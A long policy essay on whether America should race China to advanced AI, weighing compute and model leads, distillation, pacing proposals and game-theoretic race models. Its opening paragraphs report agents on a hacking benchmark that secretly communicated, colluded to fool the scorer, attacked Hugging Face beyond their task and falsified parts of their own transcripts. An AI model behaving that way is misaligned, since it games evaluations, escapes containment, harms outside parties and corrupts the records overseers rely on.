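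OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organized large projects to fool the automated scorer. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning shows they recognized the attack as outside their assignment and joined anyway. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

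OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and says it has since improved its monitoring and isolation of models.

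The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes this. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

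*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments, and AISI refers to a similar incident at Meta. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked real people and organizations during AISI's own tests. The two companies with the best grades in the Index and a government body devoted to AI security had all failed to contain the agents they were testing.

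These incidents don't show that American companies are more careless than Chinese ones. A weaker model is less able to escape, and a laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer agents. A Chinese company might also keep quiet about an escape, or never discover it. OpenAI deserves some credit for opening over a thousand transcripts to outsiders, which a less careful company might have refused to do. But anyone who wants OpenAI or Anthropic to win because it can keep its AI under control has to explain why it would succeed with much stronger AI while in a greater hurry.

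The Hugging Face attack also shows that refusal tests reveal little about whether a developer can control its model. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood FAR.AI's attempts to jailbreak it that same month. OpenAI was running the model without some of the safeguards in its public products, as developers often do in internal testing. If advanced AI ever escapes, it may well do so during a similar test.

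### Turning test results into estimates of risk

This evidence gives fairly good reason to think that OpenAI and Anthropic are currently more careful than xAI or DeepSeek, and weaker reason to think that the leading American companies are more careful than the leading Chinese ones. It gives hardly any basis for saying how much more likely one developer is than another to keep control of advanced AI.

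For someone who cares only about survival, the case for racing depends on the difference between the two actors' risks, but tests give at most a ratio. Suppose a rival's risk of catastrophe were 12 times the preferred actor's, the same ratio as the hijacking rates in CAISI's test of DeepSeek. The two risks could be 0.1% and 1.2%, or 5% and 60%. In the earlier example, racing raises A's chance of winning from 60% to 80%. That shift towards the safer actor would by itself lower the overall risk by 0.22 percentage points in the first case and by 11 in the second. Racing would make survival more likely only if haste added less risk than that.

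The ratio may not last. If advanced AI is easy to control, even mediocre developers will succeed, and if it is extremely hard, even the best will probably fail. Differences in competence matter most between these extremes, where a few more months of testing or a better monitoring system could determine whether a developer succeeds.

The risk from an American victory depends on which American developer wins. Suppose a careful American developer has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, a careless one has a 30% risk, and a Chinese rival has a 20% risk. If there is a 75% chance that an American winner would be careful, the average American risk is 15%, which is lower than the Chinese rival's. If haste cuts that chance to 50%, the average American risk rises to 20% and the safety advantage disappears, even though no developer has become less careful.

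## Whether racing makes the preferred actor more likely to win

Premise 4 is that racing makes the preferred actor more likely to be first. This is true only if racing speeds that actor up more than it speeds up its rivals. An AI developer's progress also helps its rivals, who can copy its published ideas, train on its models' answers or steal the models themselves. They may also speed up in response.

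Suppose Chinese laboratories can reproduce every American advance six months after it appears. If American research doubles in speed, they are still six months behind. The gap in capability is larger, which could matter in a war. But America would have been first anyway, and now both countries reach advanced AI sooner, with less time for safety work. In the break-even rule, p′ equals p, so racing justifies no added risk.

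### How a leader's progress reaches its rivals

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, stolen secrets, researchers returning from American jobs, American models that Chinese engineers use as assistants, and distillation. The paper singles out distillation because it probably matters a lot and American companies could act to limit it.

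Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. It quotes a former ByteDance researcher who calls distillation, or training on another model's answers, a shortcut that saves the laboratories from building their own training data. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July the company was warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap this way. When an American company rushes to release a better model, it also gives its rivals better answers to train on.

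A company can prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but someone could still steal the model. Harjas (2026) describes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* how the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts. Harjas argues that a government's hackers could do much more damage, and that if they stole an AI able to do research better than people, America would lose its lead when it mattered most. Hacktron's break-in fell far short of copying a frontier model, but a country that races to build advanced AI with weak security may help its rival get it too.

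### How far ahead America is

Most recent estimates put the American lead in AI models at between four and nine months. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in October that it was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives a range of four to eight months.

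Test scores fit these estimates. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and claimed that it was comparable to the best available American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. A newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on October 23 and scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. A participant in the online thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) points out that an American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had first beaten that score six months earlier, on April 23. The comparison covers only released models, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how far ahead their private models are.

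The American lead in computing power, or compute, is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary by the compute researcher Lennart Heim, puts the American share of total compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Wang puts the ratio at roughly 7 to 1. Anthropic cites a study projecting a ratio of about 11 to 1 if the United States tightens its export controls.

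Copying helps explain how China can be so far behind in chips but only months behind in models. Training methods are much quicker to copy than chip factories. Heim also points out that companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a country with far fewer chips can still train a good one. The shortage does limit how many experiments it can run and how many users it can serve.

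Because so much Chinese progress depends on American work, China would probably slow down if America did, and so would take longer to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American development stopped, China would need about a year to catch up, even though the lead is only four to eight months. A six-month lead would last a year, for example, if China advanced half as fast without new American models and methods to copy.

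### Speeding up and holding the rival back

The United States could also extend its lead by denying China chips, which, as noted earlier, is not racing. A longer lead weakens the case for racing, because a country that is already almost certain to be first has little to gain by hurrying.

Anthropic's estimate that tighter controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months assumes that the government can close some large loopholes. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting to China $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced American chips. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because American law controls the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to control remote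 access as well, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

If the estimate is right, America might double or triple its lead without speeding up its own laboratories. A common objection to export controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic sees little evidence that this industry will catch up, and notes that Beijing's big investments in it began years before the controls.

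### Parrack's case that America can afford to slow down

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) makes the fullest argument that America would lose little by pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than it could, without stopping. A company could do this by limiting the compute it uses for research while continuing to sell its existing models. Parrack takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks only whether it would harm national security.

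Parrack first argues that pacing might lose no time at all, because haste causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has told more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents. A developer that paces itself can therefore beat one that rushes. This is plausible, but a few bad months at one company are weak evidence that a slower industry would reach advanced AI just as soon.

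Parrack also argues that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal most of it overnight, and that laboratories need time to protect themselves against a foreign government. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing research while rushing to improve security might leave America further ahead once AI becomes superhuman.

The main argument concerns compute, where Parrack puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that its research would be only about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. This is close to the square root of 3.5, so as a rough rule, a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its speed.

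The American laboratory could therefore match its rival's research speed with about 29% of its compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the rival, or about 57% of its total, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would keep growing. This kind of pacing gives up some of America's potential speed without letting China go faster.

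Compute also determines how many AI workers a country can run. With models of equal quality, America could run about nine times as many as China, enough to assign several AI defenders to every AI attacker. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and uses half of it for research. If America has 9 units and also uses half a unit for research, it has 8.5 left for everything else, 17 times as much as China's 0.5. Even if three American companies each matched China's entire research effort, the ratio would still be 15 to 1. This advantage is a good reason not to panic about a rival whose AI is equally good, but it is less reassuring if the rival's AI is better, because a larger number of AI defenders may not make up for their lower skill.

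Parrack considers three ways the argument might fail. The first is that China might pool its compute when America can't. The Chinese government could order its companies to combine their chips, whereas American companies compete and antitrust law limits how far they can cooperate. Pooling matters because a training run needs its chips in one project. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and that by 2030, training could take millions. If one American company had a quarter of American compute, it would have more than twice what all of China could pool. But if it had only a tenth, a pooled Chinese project would have more.

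Export controls might also fail while America was slowing down, but this would shrink its lead gradually. If smuggling and legal sales tripled China's compute, America would still have three times as much as China, and the chips would take time to ship and install. American officials could detect these chips arriving more easily than a new idea spreading.

The last danger is that America loses its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project answers that America could speed up again if China were about to pull ahead. Parrack estimates that a laboratory three months behind its rival would catch up in a little over three months if it researched 1.9 times as fast. But that estimate assumes that both have equally capable AI, which would no longer be true once China was ahead. The further ahead China got, the more its better AI would help its research, so America would have to notice early that it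 was losing its lead.

Safety rules would presumably slow American research less than a deliberate slowdown would. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten), which puts the American compute advantage at tenfold and growing. Rules that used up a tenth of American compute would cut a tenfold advantage to ninefold. By the square-root rule, they would make research about 5% slower, losing less than three weeks a year. Rules that made laboratories stop and wait would slow research more, though a company that delays a model's release for testing can usually keep doing research while it waits.

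### Spending a lead on safety

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan similar to Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead for safety work, which Alexander calls "burning the lead." The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as they were ahead of the nearest company that didn't, and use that time for alignment research. They would wait until the last moment to pause, because AI on the brink of superintelligence could help with the research. Alexander considers the plan dangerous but can't think of a better one for a world that fails to agree on a global pause.

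Amodei argued in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that there was little to gain from slowing down in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He changed his mind because AI has been improving much faster since the summer of 2026, as it increasingly builds its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face showed how badly a group of agents could behave. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He thinks one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

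He proposes three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it. Anthropic has agreed to do this regardless of what others decide. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Bauschard reports and criticizes Amodei's view that, until the last step succeeds, democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slow down more, Amodei expects those projects to pull ahead, take the risks that American companies are avoiding, and perhaps dominate democracies with AI-driven drones.

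This is a sensible rule for someone who believes premise 3, because the first months of a slowdown reduce the chance of being first much less than later months do. Suppose America has a 92% chance of being first if it races, 90% if it slows by three months and 50% if it slows by a year. If v is 0.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10% when America slows, racing instead of slowing by three months justifies less than 1 percentage point of added risk, while racing instead of slowing by a year justifies almost 20.

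But the rule is hard to apply. An American official who thinks the lead is nine months when it is four could give it away. The rule may also be too strict, because China would slow down too, and a lead of four to eight months might give the United States about a year. A country that uses up its whole lead also ends up level with its rival in a close race, which Anthropic says discourages careful testing, so it would be wiser to keep a few months in reserve.

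How much the extra time would improve safety is mostly guesswork. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which AI takes over permanently in 75% of cases if development goes at full speed, but in only about 40% if America slows down under strict risk limits while staying ahead of China. If slowing also cut America's chance of being first from 90% to 60%, it would still be better unless v was below about −0.6. Even someone who thinks a Chinese victory is as bad as extinction should therefore favor slowing. This result depends on the very large drop in risk. If slowing lowered the risk only from 75% to 70%, the same person should favor racing.

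Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that moving compute away from research that makes AI more capable, with a 15% cap from January 2027, would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. They doubt that this delay would be enough to prevent a takeover, and would use the year to prepare something more lasting.

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposes American laws to carry out the plan. They would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. They would also pace development by setting a speed limit that prevents AI from fully taking over its own development. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that America has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He backs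 three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to protect that advantage. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

The second essay relies more on holding China back, which is the better strategy for someone who wants both safety and an American victory. But it makes diplomacy with China harder, and Amodei also wants China to cooperate. China's commerce ministry called his first essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need to work with China while openly trying to widen the American lead.

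### Critics who say that any slowdown hands China the lead

*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), a Washington Post column, argues that America must not slow down at all. It relies on Chris Brose, the president of the defense company Anduril. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, Brose says, America could have built more and caught up. But better AI builds better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up.

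If Brose is right, America's lead should be growing quickly, because it has better AI and many times more compute. Yet Chinese models have stayed within several months of American ones, partly by copying them. Brose could reply that AI has only recently begun to speed up its own development, so the effect may not be visible yet. That is fair, but it also gives a reason to expect the lead to grow even if America doesn't race. His argument shows that losing the lead would be very damaging, but not that delaying by two months would lose a six-month lead.

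Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "self-sabotage" because it would threaten both ways of winning, which are reaching superintelligence first and releasing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months, and fears that Amodei's proposed inspections and release tests would stop American companies from competing.

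This is a reasonable objection to some of Amodei's proposals, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after releasing it. But the objection concerns what companies publish, not how fast they work. The two ways of winning also conflict, because an American company that published its best model would gain users in the developing world but also let Chinese laboratories have the model without stealing it.

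### Whether China is racing

Beijing has chosen to go slower than it could in one respect, though Premise 4 usually assumes that China is already going as fast as it can. The American government cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but no chips had arrived because Beijing told the buyers to wait, according to a reader's comment on the Asia Society's website. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* calculates that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip, and 50% more memory bandwidth. A government that thought the next two years would decide the race would surely have taken the H200s.

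Beijing may have refused the American chips to protect Huawei's sales, so that China no longer needs such chips in ten years. Chinese companies can also still rent better chips abroad. The refusal suggests that Beijing is preparing for a long contest, not that it doesn't care about AI. Chinese courts have ruled in favor of workers whose employers replaced them with AI, which a government determined to automate regardless of the consequences would be unlikely to welcome. But those rulings affect how businesses use AI and don't slow the laboratories that develop it.

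Some evidence points the other way. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Chinese laboratories are working on AI that can improve itself. Executives at the leading ones say a shortage of chips is holding them back, which suggests they would go faster if they could. One told an interviewer that access to American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference.

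Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress", partly because of these shortages and partly because of government policy. Beijing's AI+ programme, for instance, promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, and government planners give robots high priority. The evidence is consistent with Chinese companies wanting to reach the frontier while their government cares more about factories and independence than about being first to superintelligence.

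If that is correct, America has less to fear from slowing down. Chinese laboratories that already use every chip they can get couldn't speed up much in response, and they would have fewer American advances to copy. But Beijing could change its policy within weeks by accepting the H200s and ordering its companies to pool their compute. It would be most likely to do so if it were convinced that America was about to win.

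## How caring who wins makes the race more dangerous

The value gap and the risk that racing adds are linked, although the break-even rule treats them as separate numbers. The worse each side thinks it would be for the other to win, the more safety it will give up to prevent that. Beijing would probably hurry if it expected an American victory, much as Washington hurries because it fears a Chinese one.

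### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a short mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is high, but a less capable team can win by taking risks when µ is low.

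Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". The break-even rule uses the same scale but writes the value of a rival's success as v, so enmity is the value gap under another name. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred, since a team could admire its rival's engineers and still have a high e because it expects their government to abuse the AI.

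In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams all have the same information, they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, while losing to an equally safe rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/µ. But its AI is now more dangerous by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, at which point se/µ = 1/n. This gives

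s = µ/(en) if µ < en, and otherwise s = 1

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. If µ is 1, two teams with an e of 1 choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% risk of disaster. With an e of 0.75 the risk is about 33%, and with an e of 0.5 there is none, because teams no longer gain by cutting safety. Adding teams raises the risk, since each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless. Five teams face an 80% risk with an e of 1 and a 60% risk with an e of 0.5.

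### When teams know how strong they are

Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams when µ is 1.

| Enmity, e | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
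| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability chooses s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Weaker teams therefore take bigger risks. With two teams and an e of 1, the strongest possible team chooses 0.5, the same level every team would choose if none knew any capabilities, and every weaker team chooses less. The average risk over the possible winners is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(e(n − 1) + 1)), if µ is at most e(n − 1) + 1.

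When every team has full information, safety depends on Δ, the strongest team's lead over the second. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2 if e is 1, but 0.4 if e is 0.5, and complete safety if e is 0.2. How much safety Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety could achieve therefore depends on how badly the runner-up wants to win.

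When µ is at least e, the overall risk is then 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). Most of it comes from close races, in which the leader has almost no lead to give up for safety. Full knowledge is never worse than partial knowledge in the table, but it can be. If µ is 2 and e is 1, two teams face a 42% risk when they know everything and a 33% risk when each knows only its own capability.

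The bottom row matters for anyone who thinks a moderate value gap is harmless. The 0% applies only if developers have no idea where they stand in the race. Real developers know roughly, so the last column is probably closer to the truth.

### What the model means for the break-even rule

In all three cases, the teams' cuts in safety cancel out, so the strongest team wins, as it would have if every team had been completely safe. Because p′ equals p, the tolerable added risk under the break-even rule is zero, yet the teams add as much as 67 percentage points of risk.

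When teams care who wins, cutting safety looks sensible to each one on its own. Suppose two teams don't know their capabilities, µ is 1, and only the first team cares who wins, with an e of 1. If both are completely safe, the first team has an even chance of winning, which it values at 0.5. Its best choice is to lower its safety to about 0.82. It then wins about 67% of the time, and its expected value rises to 0.67 × 0.82, or about 0.54. The risk of disaster is about 12%. If the second team comes to care as much about winning, that gain disappears. Both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, each again wins half the time, and the expected value for each falls to 0.25.

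This can mislead people who use the rule. In the earlier example, lowering v from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the tolerable added risk from 10 points to about 16, so racing looks easier to justify. But if both sides lower v this way, e rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the actual risk in the no-information case rises from zero to 33%.

A supporter of racing could reply that e describes the future and isn't just an attitude. If a rival would impose a permanent tyranny, it would be foolish to pretend otherwise to calm the race. That is true, but an e of 0.75 is equally dangerous whether it is well founded or mistaken. Anyone who applies the rule has to estimate what p′ and r′ will be after the rival responds, and that response depends on how much the rival fears losing. Exaggeration is therefore harmful. When an American official tells voters that nothing else will matter if China wins, officials in Beijing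 can reasonably conclude that America plans to use a victory in the same way.

### Races with more than one decision

Armstrong's teams choose only once, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states choose again in every period as their knowledge grows. Each state can wait, use a modest version of the technology that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster for both states. In this model, too, more enmity never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it.

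However, a wide gap can be more dangerous than a narrow one. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, and so does one that doesn't much mind losing. The dangerous rival is behind but still capable, and desperate to win. It uses a technology it barely understands because waiting would probably mean defeat, and the leader may then hurry to finish before its rival causes a disaster. If the rival caught up, both could be more careful. So if China regards an American victory as intolerable and has AI capable enough to take risks with, widening the American lead could make the race more dangerous.

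Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with e at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%, and neither uses it if the risk is above about 20%. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because states would start using a version they would otherwise have left alone. Larger improvements do help, and so do small ones when enmity is high, since the states are then already using the dangerous version.

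The race may also have no fixed end. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, they may end up either racing or keeping to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and even selfish firms can keep to a safe pace.

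Fudenberg and Koh's model is more hopeful than Tan's, in which holding back prevents nothing because the rival is about to deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can lower the danger by pausing, and a firm that starts racing can expect its rival to do the same.

### Which kinds of information are dangerous

The finding that knowledge makes races riskier is less robust than the finding about enmity, because it relies partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so that a weaker state sometimes wins. They find that races are then safer when states know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, unless a small lead is nearly certain to decide the race. States that discover a wide gap compete less, and this usually outweighs the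 extra risks taken by states that discover they are level.

The American atomic bomb project shows how ignorance of a rival can be dangerous. Some scientists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, but the project went ahead, partly out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

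The effect of information also depends on what it reveals. News that a rival is almost level may frighten a company into cutting corners, but evidence that the rival is keeping to an agreed pace gives the company a reason to do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to pace themselves if they can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. If capabilities stay hidden for six months and safety advances at half the top speed of development, a firm that cheats gains three months of full-speed progress. Quick reports from outside evaluators on what companies had built would make cheating less tempting.

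### More companies, and precautions that cost nothing

In most of the models, extra competitors make the race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), dividing the same resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, each firm races even though it expects artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off on average.

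In the 2013 model, there is an exception where having more teams lowers the risk. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk is about 0.5% with five teams, compared with 2% with two. This exception requires skill to matter far more than the speed gained by carelessness, which seems unlikely if companies can save months by skipping tests.

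Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate how much of the danger comes from wanting to win and how much comes from ignoring harm to others. In the paper's model, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, and they face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize, while each company still ignored the harm to the others, would close more than 90% of that gap in risk. The contest accounts for a smaller share of the gap if Gan first removes the companies' disregard for harm to each other, and its average share over both orders is 65%.

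The prize here is commercial, but it has the same effect as enmity, because a company loses it when someone else comes first. The numbers are only illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race as fast as they do in that scenario. Still, in the model, requiring every company to put a quarter of its computing power into safety would lower the risk only from 75% to about 54%, which is a reason to doubt that safety spending alone would be enough.

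All these results assume that precautions usually slow development or use up resources. A participant in the online discussion *ai arms race* objects that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to work at all. An agent that deletes its customer's files is dangerous and hard to sell, so companies have a selfish reason to fix it. This should weaken the link between enmity and risk for failures that customers notice. But companies have little selfish reason to take precautions against an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist shutdown, because customers would see no difference before then.

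The 2013 model probably understates the danger because it assumes that only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's safety matters too, since each side can then rely on the other's caution instead of taking its own precautions.

### Trusting only oneself

A developer that doesn't dislike its rival's values can still have a large value gap if it thinks the rival is more likely to lose control of its AI. Tan calls the extra motive this creates the "saviour premium".

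Suppose deploying an AI costs 10 and the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, whoever builds it. If the winner takes everything, a developer in Tan's model deploys as soon as a safe AI would be worth 20, because half of 20 covers the cost. If the developer instead believes that its rival's AI has only a 40% chance of being safe, and that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 50, deploying first seems to prevent an expected loss of 5 (10% of 50), so it deploys once a safe AI would be worth 10. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 100, it deploys even if a safe AI would be worth nothing.

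The developer that most fears catastrophe therefore deploys soonest, provided it also thinks it is the safer one. This fits the extended break-even rule, under which a safer actor may have reason to race for the sake of survival. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. A Lowy Institute commentary applies Tan's model to Washington and Beijing. In its view, both governments understand that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first.

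### How people behave in race games

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 volunteers online, each playing a company that chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. The player who got furthest won a large prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The maximum chance of that loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

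Neither of the main predictions the researchers registered in advance held up. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. In the most detailed analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player who was level and had just played safe would choose unsafe development.

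The finding in the title is weaker. Being ahead went with safer play in some analyses, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed ones. The experiment also provides little evidence about enmity, because every pair competed for the same prize and an accident hurt only the player who caused it. It does suggest that people copy a rival's carelessness even when the personal risk is high, which could make a race more dangerous even if the competitors don't dislike each other.

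Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war-game set in 2026 in which each team thinks that winning would bring unimaginable power and dreads what the other would do with it. The American team blocks all chip exports to China, and the moderator announces that this has made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. We can't use a game like this to estimate how likely such events are, because its designers choose much of what follows from each move. But the game includes moves that the formulas leave out. A side that can't bear to lose can also attack its rival or cut off its supplies, which adds a risk of war.

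### Making defeat less costly

If enmity makes a race dangerous, rivals could lower the risk by agreeing that the loser will share in the benefits. In Tan's example without the saviour premium, a developer deploys once a safe AI would be worth 20. That threshold doubles to 40 if the loser is sure to get a quarter of the prize, and neither side has any reason to rush if the loser gets half. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* presents another model, in which companies agree to share their winnings before anyone has a clear lead. In theory, this can make the race completely safe and leave every company expecting to be better off. The gains are largest where the race would otherwise be most dangerous.

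Money closes only part of the gap between countries. A share of the profits wouldn't reassure an American who fears Chinese surveillance, and the Chinese Communist Party would want a guarantee that it could stay in power. Such a guarantee might lower e a lot, but the loser couldn't enforce it, which is also the weakness of the deal Aschenbrenner would offer Beijing.

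## Companies that race because they distrust the others

OpenAI began as an attempt to stop Google from building advanced AI first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." His email contains premises 1 and 3 of the case for racing. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* collects them.

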